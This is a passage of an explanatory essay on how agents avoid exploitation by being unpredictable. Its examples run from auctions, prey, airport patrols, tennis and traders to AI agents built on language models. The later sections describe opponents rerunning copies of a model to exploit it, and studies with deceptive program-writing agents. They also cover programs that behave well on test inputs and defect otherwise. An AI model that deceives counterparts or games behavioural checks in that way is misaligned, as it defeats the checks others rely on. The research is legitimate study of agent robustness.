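The buyer has gained $300 by round 600 but finishes with $150. The seller can take nearly all of the $600 by offering more bids with carefully timed free and expensive periods. The seller needs to know how the buyer learns, but the same auction works whatever the buyer's values are. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends this result to several buyers, where the seller must also find out which buyer values the item most.

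These sellers reduce the buyer's share but don't impose a sure loss. A no-regret buyer compares its results with those of each single action, including never bidding, so on average it can't end up noticeably worse off than if it had stayed away. It loses money in many of the later rounds and would have been better off leaving at round 600, but it had no way to know that the high prices would last.

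The full scheme depends on luring the buyer into bidding more than the item is worth to it. A buyer that never overbids is safer but can still be exploited. Braverman and colleagues describe a more ordinary auction for such a buyer, in which a bid of 50 cents always wins and a bid of 25 cents wins only after the first third of the game. Over 1,200 rounds, this auction would earn the seller $350.

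They also describe a buyer that resists exploitation. For each value the item can have, this buyer compares its results with what it would have earned by always making the same bid, for every possible bid, and by bidding as it did when the item was worth less. In the example, the buyer would notice that when the item was worth 50 cents, it would have done better to follow the rule it used at 25 cents, which stopped bidding at round 800. No seller can earn noticeably more from such a buyer than by charging the best fixed price. This buyer is as self-interested as the first one, but it avoids exploitation because it checks its past choices against more alternatives.

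### Learners that resist manipulation

Recent work extends this protection to games in which players have private information or make several moves in a row, such as auctions and poker. Theorists have proposed several definitions of swap regret for these games. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) introduced one, profile swap regret, in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*. They proved that an opponent can't manipulate a learner whose profile swap regret becomes negligible per round. For any other learner, there is some game in which an opponent can manipulate it. They also gave an efficient learning method that meets this condition. An opponent's total gain from manipulating a learner that uses the method grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so the gain per round shrinks toward zero.

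A learner with a limited budget faces a different difficulty. It must decide whether to spend now or save for later, and an opponent can make either choice look wrong afterward, so no learner can guarantee low regret against every opponent. In *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) nevertheless constructed a learner that an opponent can't manipulate. It forecasts the results of the opponent's play and chooses its best affordable reply. For each reply, its forecasts stay calibrated over the rounds in which it gave that reply. Like Foster and Vohra's forecaster, it draws its forecasts at random. Against an opponent that keeps to fixed odds, the learner also earns nearly as much as its budget allows.

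Matching pennies shows that a learner has to randomize to be safe in every game, but Fikioris and colleagues point out that this isn't necessary in every market. In one common kind of auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder with a budget can bid its values multiplied by a single number, which it lowers after overspending and raises after underspending. Their earlier work showed that a deterministic rule of this kind resists manipulation under a mild assumption about the bidders' values. The rule is completely predictable, but an opponent gains little from predicting it because of how the auction is structured.

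Several learners facing the same opponent are harder to protect than one. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sellers whose pricing programs all deal with the owner of an online marketplace. Even if no seller has any swap regret, the owner may gain by changing its behavior over time to exploit how the sellers' programs interact. The sellers could prevent this by sharing a secret source of random numbers and acting as a single player, but competitors may not trust each other enough, and the law may restrict what they can share.

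Collina and colleagues found learning rules that protect the sellers without a shared source, as long as all the sellers follow them. Each round, the programs have to compute a Nash equilibrium of a game among the sellers, which can take too long when there are many sellers or many possible prices. The paper also proves that no method can avoid this problem in general, because any fast way to protect the sellers in every game would also be a fast way to find Nash equilibria.

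## What prey, patrols, athletes and traders do about being predicted

Animals, police forces, tennis players and investment funds all face opponents who try to predict what they will do. Most research on how they respond shows that an agent varies its behavior, or that somebody decided it should. Very little shows that exploitation made predictable agents rarer, as selection requires.

### Prey

In 1970 the biologists D. A. Humphries and P. M. Driver proposed that many animals flee erratically because a predator can't aim well at prey whose next turn it can't predict. They called such behavior protean, after Proteus, a Greek sea god who escaped his captors by changing shape.

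A predictable escape can be fatal. Many fish react to a disturbance by turning sharply away from it. The tentacled snake exploits this by moving its body to startle a fish toward its head, then striking where the fish is about to be. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022) cite Kenneth Catania's study of this snake in *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics* as a reason to think that predators can anticipate prey that always flee the same way. Fish have still kept the reflex, presumably because it works against most other predators.

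Owls and snakes also hunt desert rodents by striking at the point where they expect the animal to be. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference*, compared jerboas, which hop on two legs, with jirds, which run on four legs in the same desert in western China. They put each animal in a fenced square five meters wide, had a person at each end frighten it toward the other, and tracked its movements on video. They then calculated the entropy of each species' movements,

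H = −Σ p(i) log p(i),

where p(i) is the probability that an animal makes move i. With logarithms to base 2, an animal that turns left and right equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that turns left 90 percent of the time has about 0.47 bits. If it can also leap in either direction, and makes all four moves equally often, its entropy rises to 2 bits.

Movement is continuous, so Moore and colleagues used a version of the formula that can give negative numbers. The entropy was −9.9 for one jerboa species, −12.6 for another and −13.9 for the jirds. The first jerboa species was clearly less predictable than the jirds, but the difference between the second and the jirds fell just short of statistical significance. The jerboas also spent more time away from the walls. In a laboratory test, a related jerboa species spent more time in the bright, open part of a box than jirds did, which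 suggests that jerboas have less to fear in the open.

This evidence is indirect because people stood in for the owls and snakes, and nobody measured how many animals a predator would have caught. The field data came from only five, three and three animals. The entropy measure counts how often an animal makes different movements, but not their order. A jerboa that strictly alternated left and right turns would therefore score as high as one that turned at random, even though a predator could learn the alternating pattern.

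The best sign of selection for unpredictability is that hopping on two legs evolved separately in the rodents of several deserts. Moore and colleagues cite studies in which kangaroo rats, a North American example, escaped more often than neighboring rodents that run on four legs. But hopping may have spread because it helps an animal leap or accelerate, with unpredictability as a side effect.

Szopa-Comley and Ioannou used a robot to separate unpredictability from other abilities. They trained 28 blue acaras, a predatory fish, to take food from artificial prey that the robot moved with magnets from under the tank. When a fish came within 27 centimeters, the prey fled in a straight line. It fled at the same angle in all 20 trials for half of the fish, and at random angles for the other half.

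The fish used what they learned about predictable prey. They approached faster when the prey was going to flee directly away, which makes for a longer chase, and more slowly when it was going to cut back past them. Fish facing random prey approached at an intermediate speed whatever the escape angle, but on average they caught the prey just as quickly as fish facing predictable prey. When the prey cut back at a sharp angle, they made up for their lack of information by accelerating harder.

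So the predators gained little from predicting their prey, except perhaps some saved energy. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou suggest that the fish were trying to catch prey quickly enough without using much energy, since a fast approach would have shortened every chase. If random prey are more tiring to catch, predators might switch to other prey, which would still favor unpredictability, but the experiment did not test this.

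The result makes sense given when the fish had to decide. A fish chasing its prey can see which way the prey goes and correct its course, so it doesn't need to predict the direction. It resembles the trader in a money pump, who gets paid only after the agent has chosen. A snake can't correct its strike after launching it, so it is more like the predictor in matching pennies. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou also expect unpredictable escapes to work better against predators that ambush their prey. They note that the prey in their experiment fled slowly and never changed direction during the chase.

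Continual turning does seem to help prey. *Prey jitters; protean behaviour in grouped prey* describes a test in which people acted as predators and the prey changed direction abruptly. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou report that such turns made people's aim less accurate, both in this test and in a later experiment with virtual prey. *Condition dependence of (un)predictability in escape behavior of a grasshopper species* also cites evidence that crustaceans behave more unpredictably when they detect signs of a predator. One would expect this if unpredictability is useful but has drawbacks, although it shows individual animals adjusting their behavior, not predators removing the predictable ones.

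Animals may also vary their escapes for reasons unrelated to predictability. The model in *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model* calculates which directions give prey the largest head start, allowing for the time it takes to turn. It often finds two or more good directions, just as an expected utility maximizer can have two equally good options. Prey that use several of these directions are harder to predict and lose almost none of their head start, so observing varied escapes isn't enough to tell whether the head start or the unpredictability produced them.

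### Airport patrols

Since August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR to randomize when they put checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals they patrol with dogs. In Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*, one of ARMOR's designers explains that the police worried most about a vehicle bomb and about attackers who might watch the airport beforehand to find holes in its security.

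The program treats the police as a leader who commits to known probabilities and the attacker as a follower who learns them before acting. Suppose the police have one dog team and two terminals. An attack on an unguarded terminal is worth 10 to the attacker at terminal A and 4 at terminal B, and costs the police the same amount. If the team is there, the attacker loses 2 and the police lose nothing. Let c be the probability that the team is at A. An attack on A is then worth

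10(1 − c) − 2c = 10 − 12c

to the attacker, and an attack on B is worth

4c − 2(1 − c) = 6c − 2.

These are equal when c is two thirds. To find the best schedule, the program takes each terminal in turn, finds the values of c that would make the attacker choose it, and picks the value that gives the police the smallest average loss. If c is below two thirds, the attacker will choose A and the police will lose at least about 3.33 on average. If c is above two thirds, the attacker will choose B and the police can keep their average loss close to 2.67. They should therefore guard A slightly more than two thirds of the time.

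| Chance that the team is at A | Terminal the attacker chooses | Average loss to the police |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | 5.0 |
| 70% | B | 2.8 |
| 100% | B | 4.0 |

Splitting the team's time equally is the worst of these schedules, even though it makes the team's position hardest to guess. The police need to guard each terminal according to what an attacker could gain there, and keep each day's draw secret.

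The police don't know what a given attacker wants, so ARMOR allows for several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability. Every type sees the same schedule, but each may choose a different target. With five types and eight terminals, there are 8⁵, or 32,768, combinations of targets. ARMOR's designers avoided checking each one separately by writing the task as a single optimization problem.

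In this model, the police can benefit from letting the attacker learn how often the team is at each terminal. Suppose the attacker loses 8 instead of 2 if caught, and the team is at A 60 percent of the time. An attack on either terminal is then worth −0.8 to him on average, so he will stay away if he knows the odds. If he wrongly thinks the team divides its time equally, he will value an attack on A at +1 and go ahead.

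Nobody has shown directly that the schedules prevent attacks, because attacks on airports are too rare. If an airport averaged one attack every 50 years, it would have about an 82 percent chance of going ten years without one even if its new schedule did no good. ARMOR's designers list evaluating systems in use among the open problems in their field. In a calculation like the one above, the best schedule's advantage depends on the payoffs that security experts supply and on attackers watching and reasoning as the model assumes. Officers can also override the program to fit local needs, and if they often do so in the same way, an observer will see different odds from those the program calculated.

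Other agencies have taken up the method. The Federal Air Marshal Service, for example, tried a related program for assigning marshals to international flights. This is a form of selection by imitation, but the agencies adopted the method because of an argument about adversaries and experience of running the system, not because airports with predictable patrols had suffered more attacks.

### Serves and penalty kicks

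Sport provides much better data, because the same players face the same choice thousands of times and the results are public. A tennis server chooses a direction, and the ball arrives so quickly that the receiver has to anticipate where it will go.

Suppose a server can aim wide or down the middle, and the receiver can lean either way. The server's chances of winning the point are as follows.

| | Receiver leans wide | Receiver leans to the middle |
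|---|---|---|
| Serve wide | 60% | 90% |
| Serve down the middle | 70% | 50% |

In equilibrium the receiver leans wide 80 percent of the time and the server serves wide 40 percent of the time. The wide serve is the better shot, but the server uses it less often because the receiver guards against it. Each serve then wins 66 percent of the time. Researchers can't see how the receiver leans, but they can check whether serves in different directions win equally often. If one direction wins more often, the server could win more points by using it more.

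The economists Mark Walker and John Wooders ran this test in 2001 on ten famous matches, which gave them 40 comparisons. In nearly all of them, the win rates for serves in the two directions were statistically indistinguishable. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) points out that this was weak evidence. The win rates differed by at least five percentage points in 29 of the 40 comparisons, but only two of the differences were significant. Walker and Wooders had 3,216 serves, or about 80 per comparison. With 40 serves in each direction, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 11 points.

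*Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) repeated the test with nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Men's win rates fitted the theory very closely, and women's less closely. Higher-ranked players came closer to equilibrium than lower-ranked ones.

We would expect that last finding if competition removed players who mix badly, but also if players learned to mix with experience, or if the abilities that make someone a good player also make them good at mixing. A study that followed players over their careers could separate these explanations by showing whether those who were easier to exploit dropped out.

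Some servers are also predictable in ways that the equal win rates don't show. *Minimax Under Pressure* examines ten of the best servers of 2010 to 2015 and separates ordinary points from pressure points, such as those where the server could lose the game. The players tended to save their best serves for pressure points. On ordinary points from the left side of the court, John Isner served wide 38 percent of the time and won 72 percent of those points, while he served down the middle 56 percent of the time and won 65 percent. Under pressure he served wide more often. Taking all the tests together, the researchers could reject equilibrium play with 95 percent confidence for six of the ten players. When they ignored pressure, they got only two individual rejections at that level.

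An opponent can use such a pattern. In the 1980 Wimbledon final, when John McEnroe served from the left side, he served to Björn Borg's stronger forehand about half the time, but only 20 percent of the time at 30–40, when losing the point would have cost him the game. By the end of the fourth-set tie-break, Borg was moving across before McEnroe served. *Minimax Under Pressure* credits Borg's fifth-set win to this anticipation, although one match can't establish that.

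Saving a good serve for the most important points may still be sensible if receivers get used to serves they see often. An observer who judged each point separately would call this a mistake.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, accounted for some of these effects by modeling the whole service game. They allowed the last two serves to affect the next one, since a server may find it easier to hit the same spot again, and the receiver may find it easier to return the ball from there. They still found unequal chances of winning for most top players, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. They estimated that the best reply to Djokovic's existing habits would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game from 71 to 91.5 percent.

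Part of this gain comes from tennis scoring, which magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 50 percent of points wins half of his service games, but one who wins 55 percent of points wins 62.3 percent of them. The estimate also assumes that Djokovic wouldn't adapt. Anderson and colleagues don't recommend the strategy to players, because it specifies one serve for each situation and a receiver would eventually learn it. But they also calculated mixed strategies that would be harder to detect, and these raised the servers' chances too. The players seem to have been wrong mainly about which serves work, since their choices were close to the best ones given their beliefs.

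The possible gains were smaller for servers who already won most of their service games. A server who wins 95 percent of his service games has little room to improve, so the smaller gains may not mean that better players make fewer mistakes.

Evidence from other sports is mixed. Anderson and colleagues report strong support for equilibrium play in football penalty kicks, where the test is whether kicks in different directions score equally often. They report strong evidence against it in how American football teams choose plays on first down and where baseball pitchers throw. Penalty kicks come closest to matching pennies, since the goalkeeper has to move at almost the same moment the kicker strikes the ball. But each player takes few of them, so researchers usually have to combine kicks against different goalkeepers, which can hide individual habits.

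Professional players are less predictable than most people in laboratory games, but years of intense competition have not made them unpredictable. Their opponents may not have noticed the remaining patterns. According to *Minimax Under Pressure*, most elite tennis players now use data analysis to predict their opponents and make themselves harder to predict, so these patterns may become a greater disadvantage.

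### Insiders who must report their trades

In financial markets, traders with private information have a strong reason to hide it. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) examines how a company insider will trade if the law requires her to report each trade after making it. It builds on Albert Kyle's 1985 model, in which one trader knows what a share is worth, others trade for unrelated reasons, and a dealer who sees only the total order sets the price. Without disclosure, the insider trades gradually so that the dealer learns the share's value slowly.

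If an informed trader has to report her trades, and always buys in proportion to how undervalued the share is, her first report will reveal its value. But a dealer who relied on this would stop changing the price in response to later orders. She could then sell a few shares in the first round to mislead him, and buy as many as she liked at a low price in the second. So this can't be an equilibrium. In equilibrium she adds a random amount to her first trade, and the dealer treats her report as useful but imperfect evidence.

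A two-round example shows how large the random part is. Suppose the share's true value has a standard deviation of $10 around its initial price, and the other traders' total order in each round has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. In the first round, the insider does best to buy about 71 shares for each dollar by which the share is undervalued, plus or minus a random amount with a standard deviation of about 707 shares. If the share is worth $10 more than its price, she buys 707 shares on average, but she sells about one time in six.

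| | Insider's average total profit |
|---|---|
| She never has to report her trades | $8,780 |
| She reports them and adds a random amount | $7,070 |
| She trades once and then everyone learns the value | $5,000 |

Disclosure therefore costs her about a fifth of her profit, but random trading lets her keep more than she would if her first trade revealed everything she knew. Prices also become accurate sooner. After the first round, the variance of the dealer's estimate is 50 percent of its starting value, compared with 69 percent if she doesn't have to report. Huddart and colleagues also conclude that disclosure lowers insiders' profits and speeds up the discovery of the right price.

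The dealer knows the insider's rule, including how much randomness she adds on average, so she needs to hide only the random amount in each particular trade. At equilibrium, she is indifferent between all possible first trades because she expects to regain in the second round whatever she loses by trading the wrong way in the first. Like a player at the equilibrium of matching pennies, she does no better by randomizing than by choosing any one option, but the dealer would interpret her reports differently if he could rule out random trades.

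*Kyle Meets Friedman* extends this kind of model to a trader who expects to receive more information later. It attributes its results to the fact that an informed trader gains nothing from being able to commit. By contrast, visible commitment helped the responder in the ultimatum game.

It is hard to tell whether real insiders trade this way, because a sale meant to mislead looks like a sale by someone who needs cash. *Corporate insiders' exploitation of investors' anchoring bias at the 52-week high* (2023) reports that male board members and insiders with long investment horizons are more likely to disguise their trades. This suggests that some insiders choose to do this, but not that those who don't are disappearing.

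Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski found in *Decoding Inside Information* that outsiders can partly tell which insider trades are informative. All the useful information is in the irregular trades. Some insiders trade on a predictable routine, and others can easily forecast these trades but can't exploit them, because they contain no information about the company's future.

### A fund that announces its trades

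A trader with no private information may do better to announce a large trade in advance. The United States Oil Fund lets investors bet on the oil price. It holds futures, which are contracts to buy oil at a later date, and each month it must sell the contracts about to expire and buy later ones. It publishes the dates of these "rolls" on its website, and anyone can estimate their size from the fund's assets. In February 2009, the roll made up 16 percent of the day's trading in the expiring contract.

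Theorists disagree about how others will use this information. Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer argued in 1991 that an announcement, which they called sunshine trading, attracts buyers and so gets such a fund a better price. Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen showed in 2005 how predators could sell ahead of the fund, drive the price down, and buy back cheaply once it had sold. The *Wall Street Journal* took the second view in 2009, quoting a trader who compared profiting from the fund's rolls to taking candy from a baby.

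Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2015) showed in *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades* that either theory can be right, depending on how quickly prices recover after a trade. Suppose a fund has to sell 20 contracts when the price is $100, and each contract sold lowers the price by 5 cents. If nobody else knows about the sale, the fund gets $99 per contract. Traders who do know can trade before, during and after it, as long as they buy as many contracts as they sell overall.

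| Who else knows | Fund's price if the market recovers at once | Fund's price if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $99.00 | $99.00 |
| One trader | $99.33 | $98.67 |
| Many competing traders | $99.67 | $99.00 |

In the first column, a single informed trader sells 3.33 contracts before the fund does, buys 6.67 from the fund, and sells the rest afterward. This spreads the sale over three periods, so the fund gets a better price even though the trader sold ahead of it. In the second column, the same trader sells 13.33 contracts beforehand. The price is still low when the fund sells, so the trader profits at the fund's expense. Competition between informed traders removes this harm.

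Bessembinder and colleagues then examined the fund's twelve rolls between March 2008 and February 2009, using records that identified the account behind every trade. The market for the expiring contract recovered quickly on roll days, with only about 1.4 percent of a trade's temporary effect on the price remaining after a minute. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed slightly, from 1.17 to 1.13 hundredths of a percent, despite the extra selling. The number of accounts supplying offers to trade rose from 9,698 to 10,470 in the expiring contract and from 860 to 1,416 in the next one.

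They also sorted accounts by what they did before, during and after the roll, and compared roll weeks with other weeks. More accounts than usual sold before the roll and bought while the fund was selling, as the model predicts for a market that recovers. The number of accounts that sold alongside the fund, as predators would, did not increase.

The fund still paid for its rolls, because prices moved against it by about a quarter of a percent each time, or 3 percent a year. Bessembinder and colleagues consider this a moderate charge for handling such large trades, and prices returned to normal before the old contract expired. But prices also began to move before the roll, which the researchers attribute partly to others trading ahead of the fund. The fund received less than it would have if others had charged nothing to trade with it, but it seems to have lost less than it would have if it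 had surprised the market. Nobody can be sure, because the fund never made an unannounced roll for comparison.

Despite these costs, the fund's assets grew from $0.47 billion to $3.92 billion during the year of the study, probably because investors wanted to bet on oil and either didn't notice the costs or accepted them. Many observers blamed the fund again when the price of an oil contract fell below zero in April 2020, but Fernandez-Perez, Fuertes and Miffre found in *On the Negative Pricing of WTI Crude Oil Futures* that its trades had not caused the fall.

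The fund hid only the exact time of its trades. It agreed in advance to trade at the day's closing price and let its trading partners make the offsetting trades whenever they liked. A predator would have needed to sell within minutes of those trades, before the market recovered, but could not know when they would happen. Some funds hide more. When the investment company Vanguard changed the index one of its funds follows, it refused to say when the fund would trade, to protect it from traders who might buy and sell ahead of it.

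Announcing a trade works only if others believe the trader has no private information. If buyers suspect that a seller knows bad news, they will permanently lower the price they offer, and the announcement will only let them do so sooner.

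## AI systems whose opponents can predict them

An opponent who has a copy of a computer program can run it in advance on the situation the program is about to face, whereas the tennis player Björn Borg could learn John McEnroe's habits only by watching him serve. If the program is deterministic, the copy will make the same choice as the original. In a negotiation, the opponent can also restart the copy, try a slightly different offer each time, and keep the one that works best.

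Many AI agents come close to this. Companies build them on language models, which generate text by repeatedly choosing the next word or piece of a word. Some developers publish their models, and anyone can pay to use many of the others. A model normally picks each word at random, with some words more likely than others, so two copies may answer the same question differently. A setting called temperature controls how much the choices vary, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. At higher temperatures, an opponent can still estimate how likely each answer is by asking the same question many times. As Foster points out, what an opponent learns from one agent may help against every agent that uses the same model in a similar way. But the opponent may not know the owner's instructions to the agent, which can change its choices.

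### An imagined adversary

Designers often make learning programs partly random by penalizing them for moving away from a reference distribution, a set of probabilities for the available acts. Developers use a penalty of this kind when they train language models on human preferences, with an earlier version of the model as the reference. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, proved that a program with such a penalty chooses as if it faced an adversary. The program maximizes

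Σₓ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σₓ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x)),

where p(x) is the probability that it takes act x, p₀(x) is the reference probability, and a larger β means a smaller penalty. The second sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The best p(x) is proportional to p₀(x) × exp(βU(x)).

Suppose one act has a utility of 1 and the other 0, the reference gives each a probability of one half, and β is 1. The program then takes the better act with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73 percent. If β were 3, the probability would be about 95 percent.

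An adversary can take the place of the penalty. It sees the program's probabilities, but not the draw, and subtracts an amount C(x) from the value of each act. The adversary loses Σₓ p₀(x) × exp(βC(x)) by doing this, so large values of C(x) are very damaging to it. Ortega and Lee show that the program's best probabilities are the same as under the penalty. When β is 1, the adversary's best choice of C(x) is log(p(x)/p₀(x)), which is high for acts the program takes more often than the reference does. Against the 73 percent program, this is 0.38 for the better act and −0.62 for the other. The negative value makes the other act worth more to the program and reduces the adversary's loss. Both acts are now worth 0.62, so the program does equally well with either, as a player does at the equilibrium of matching pennies.

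| Chance of the better act | Adversary's cost on that act | Program's average after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.31 |

With no adversary, always taking the better act would bring 1, and the 73 percent program would average only 0.73.

The protection covers only some changes in reward. In this example, the program is guaranteed to average at least 0.62 only if ½exp(C₁) + ½exp(C₂) is at most 1, which means the adversary can make one act worse only by making the other better. If it took half a unit from both, the program's average would fall to 0.23. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes in reward each of several kinds of penalty protects against, and shows that the guarantees hold within those limits. In experiments reported in *Regularized Policies are Reward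 Robust* (2021), programs learned two simulated movement tasks from deliberately altered rewards and were then tested on the true ones. Programs with some added randomness did better than those with none, but too much made them worse.

All three results concern an adversary who changes rewards. They give no protection against an opponent who can predict the random draw, for instance by rerunning the program with the same random numbers. They also do not show that anyone added the penalty because of real adversaries.

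### Knowing the odds but not following them

Language models are bad at choosing at random when simply asked to. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), Llama-3 answered "heads" on all 660 coin flips at temperatures from 0 to 1. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability, using 100 separate requests for each probability. At a stated probability of 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 requests. All eight models switched almost completely from "0" to "1" as the stated probability passed 50 percent. When the models gave two answers in one reply at a stated probability of 49 percent, they usually answered "0" and then "1". This pattern brings the overall frequencies close to the target, but an opponent can predict it as easily as strict alternation in matching pennies.

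Language models can state the correct odds even when their choices don't follow them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution of such choices, it gave the correct percentages. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 the worst possible, its average distance from the target over five tasks was 0.52 when it chose one answer per call and 0.03 when it described the distribution.

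Predictability hurts a model when its opponent can see the probabilities of its moves. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had versions of Llama 3.1 play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the probabilities of the model's next move and countered the most likely one. A perfect randomizer would break even. The larger base model, which had learned only to predict text, won 34 percent of rounds and lost 49 percent. The version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions won 17 percent and lost 67 percent. In a hiding game where a perfect randomizer would escape about 86 percent of the time, the base model escaped 76 percent of the time and Meta's tuned version 31 percent. Anyone who can run a published model and knows what it has been told can obtain these probabilities.

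Foster's matching pennies experiment, from November 2026, used newer models and uneven prizes. In one version, the model earns $80 if both players choose the first side, $20 if both choose the second, and $10 if they differ. The opponent earns $20 if they differ and $10 if they match. At equilibrium, the model should choose each side half the time, because any other split would make one side better for the opponent. But when the models reasoned before answering, all six chose the $80 side in at least 95 percent of their replies. In an earlier experiment with prizes in the same proportions, 96 percent of people also chose the side with the larger prize. An opponent who knew this would always choose the other side. The model would then get about $10 instead of the $18.75 it would average at equilibrium, and the opponent would get about $20 instead of $15.

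Foster also read the reasoning in a sample of 16 replies from Gemma 4 and 12 from Qwen3.8. In every reply, the model calculated the equilibrium odds and then argued for a single choice. In one, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium but had to pick one side.

Expected utility theory permits this, because both sides have the same expected utility against an opponent who uses the equilibrium odds. A person who breaks the tie on a whim may be hard to predict, since nobody else can observe the whim, but copies of a language model tend to break the tie in the same way. When the prizes for the two sides were equal, Gemma 4 chose whichever side the prompt listed first in all 1,440 of its replies in the matching role, and the other five models did so nearly every time.

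### Giving a model a coin

Models randomize much better when they use a random-number generator. When Foster specified the odds and made a generator available, all six models used it in almost every decision, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game, where they had to work out that they should randomize, some models often didn't use it. Gemma 4 used it in 98 percent of its decisions when the prizes were even, but in only 7 percent when they were uneven.

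Claude Haiku 5.5 drew a number from the generator in nearly every game decision, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 85 percent of those with uneven prizes. Opponents couldn't gain measurably against either model. They gained 4 to 14 percent against the other four, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Gemini 3.8 Flash, after seeing only 5 replies to each prompt from Gemini and 20 from each of the other three. Foster didn't test the companies' most capable models, which might use the generator more reliably.

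*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) also separated the decision to randomize from the ability to do it. In the game it used, each player has seven horses of different speeds and picks an unused one for each of seven races. Picking at random is an equilibrium strategy, and the models were offered a random pick before every race, so they didn't have to generate one themselves. Each pair of the five models played ten tournaments. The two weaker models kept to their own schemes even when the instructions said that random choice was the equilibrium. With the same hint, the stronger models took the random picks much more often, but they stopped doing so against weaker opponents to exploit their patterns. Exploiting patterns wins more races against a predictable opponent, but it leaves the stronger model vulnerable to an opponent that only pretends to be predictable.

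A model can also produce usable randomness without a random-number generator. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string of characters and calculate their choice from it, for example by adding up the character codes and taking the remainder after division by 3. For two of the five models they tested, the frequencies of the choices came close to those of a random-number generator. In rock-paper-scissors, a model using this method roughly broke even against ten strong programs, playing 100 games against each. It did worse when told only to choose randomly.

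Those programs had access to both players' past moves, but they couldn't run the model. An opponent who ran the same model with the same instructions and the same random numbers for choosing words would get the same string, and therefore the same move. So those random numbers have to stay secret.

### Programs that read each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to predict whether each of 239 human-written programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with comments and strategy names removed from the code, and 84 percent with every name in the code scrambled. The models were less accurate on programs that randomized.

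Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs to play two games and rewrite them over ten rounds, reading its opponent's previous program each time. They told some copies to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. They used the average scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a game of collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximizers displaced both. Being readable therefore didn't reliably favor one type, though the scores came from only ten runs per pairing.

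*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger case for visible commitment. It studies a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between eight hand-written programs. One of them, DupocBot, is like FairBot in that it cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. When the programs could fully read each other's code, every simulated population ended in complete cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. DupocBot survived alongside two other cooperative programs in most populations and alone in some. Programs that defect can invade a population of programs that always cooperate, but none of the eight can earn more against DupocBot than DupocBot earns against itself.

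What a program does when it finds no proof can greatly affect its result. CupodBot, the reverse of DupocBot, cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so CupodBot gets the worst result in the game.

They also gave the programs incomplete information about each other. A program then cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 80 percent, every simulated population defected at a transparency of 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1, and cooperated at 0.48. The jump is probably this sharp because there were only eight programs, all using a fixed cutoff. The results of some pairings also depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption about that question,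 about 96 percent of populations still reached full cooperation when the programs could read each other completely, but there was no longer a single transparency threshold.

Transparency helps only if it reveals what a program will do. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change their programs' behavior without changing what the other side sees, equilibria without mixed strategies have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. If an opponent can only test a program on sample inputs, the program's owner can make it behave well on those inputs and defect on the others, so the tests don't give the opponent a reason to cooperate. The firm that pretended to have a sales bonus exploited the same weakness.

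### Randomized classifiers

Attackers can also study image classifiers, programs that label pictures, before attacking them. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label. Some early defenses added randomness or hid information that attackers had been using. Several of these looked effective at first only because attackers didn't know how they worked, and they failed when attackers adapted.

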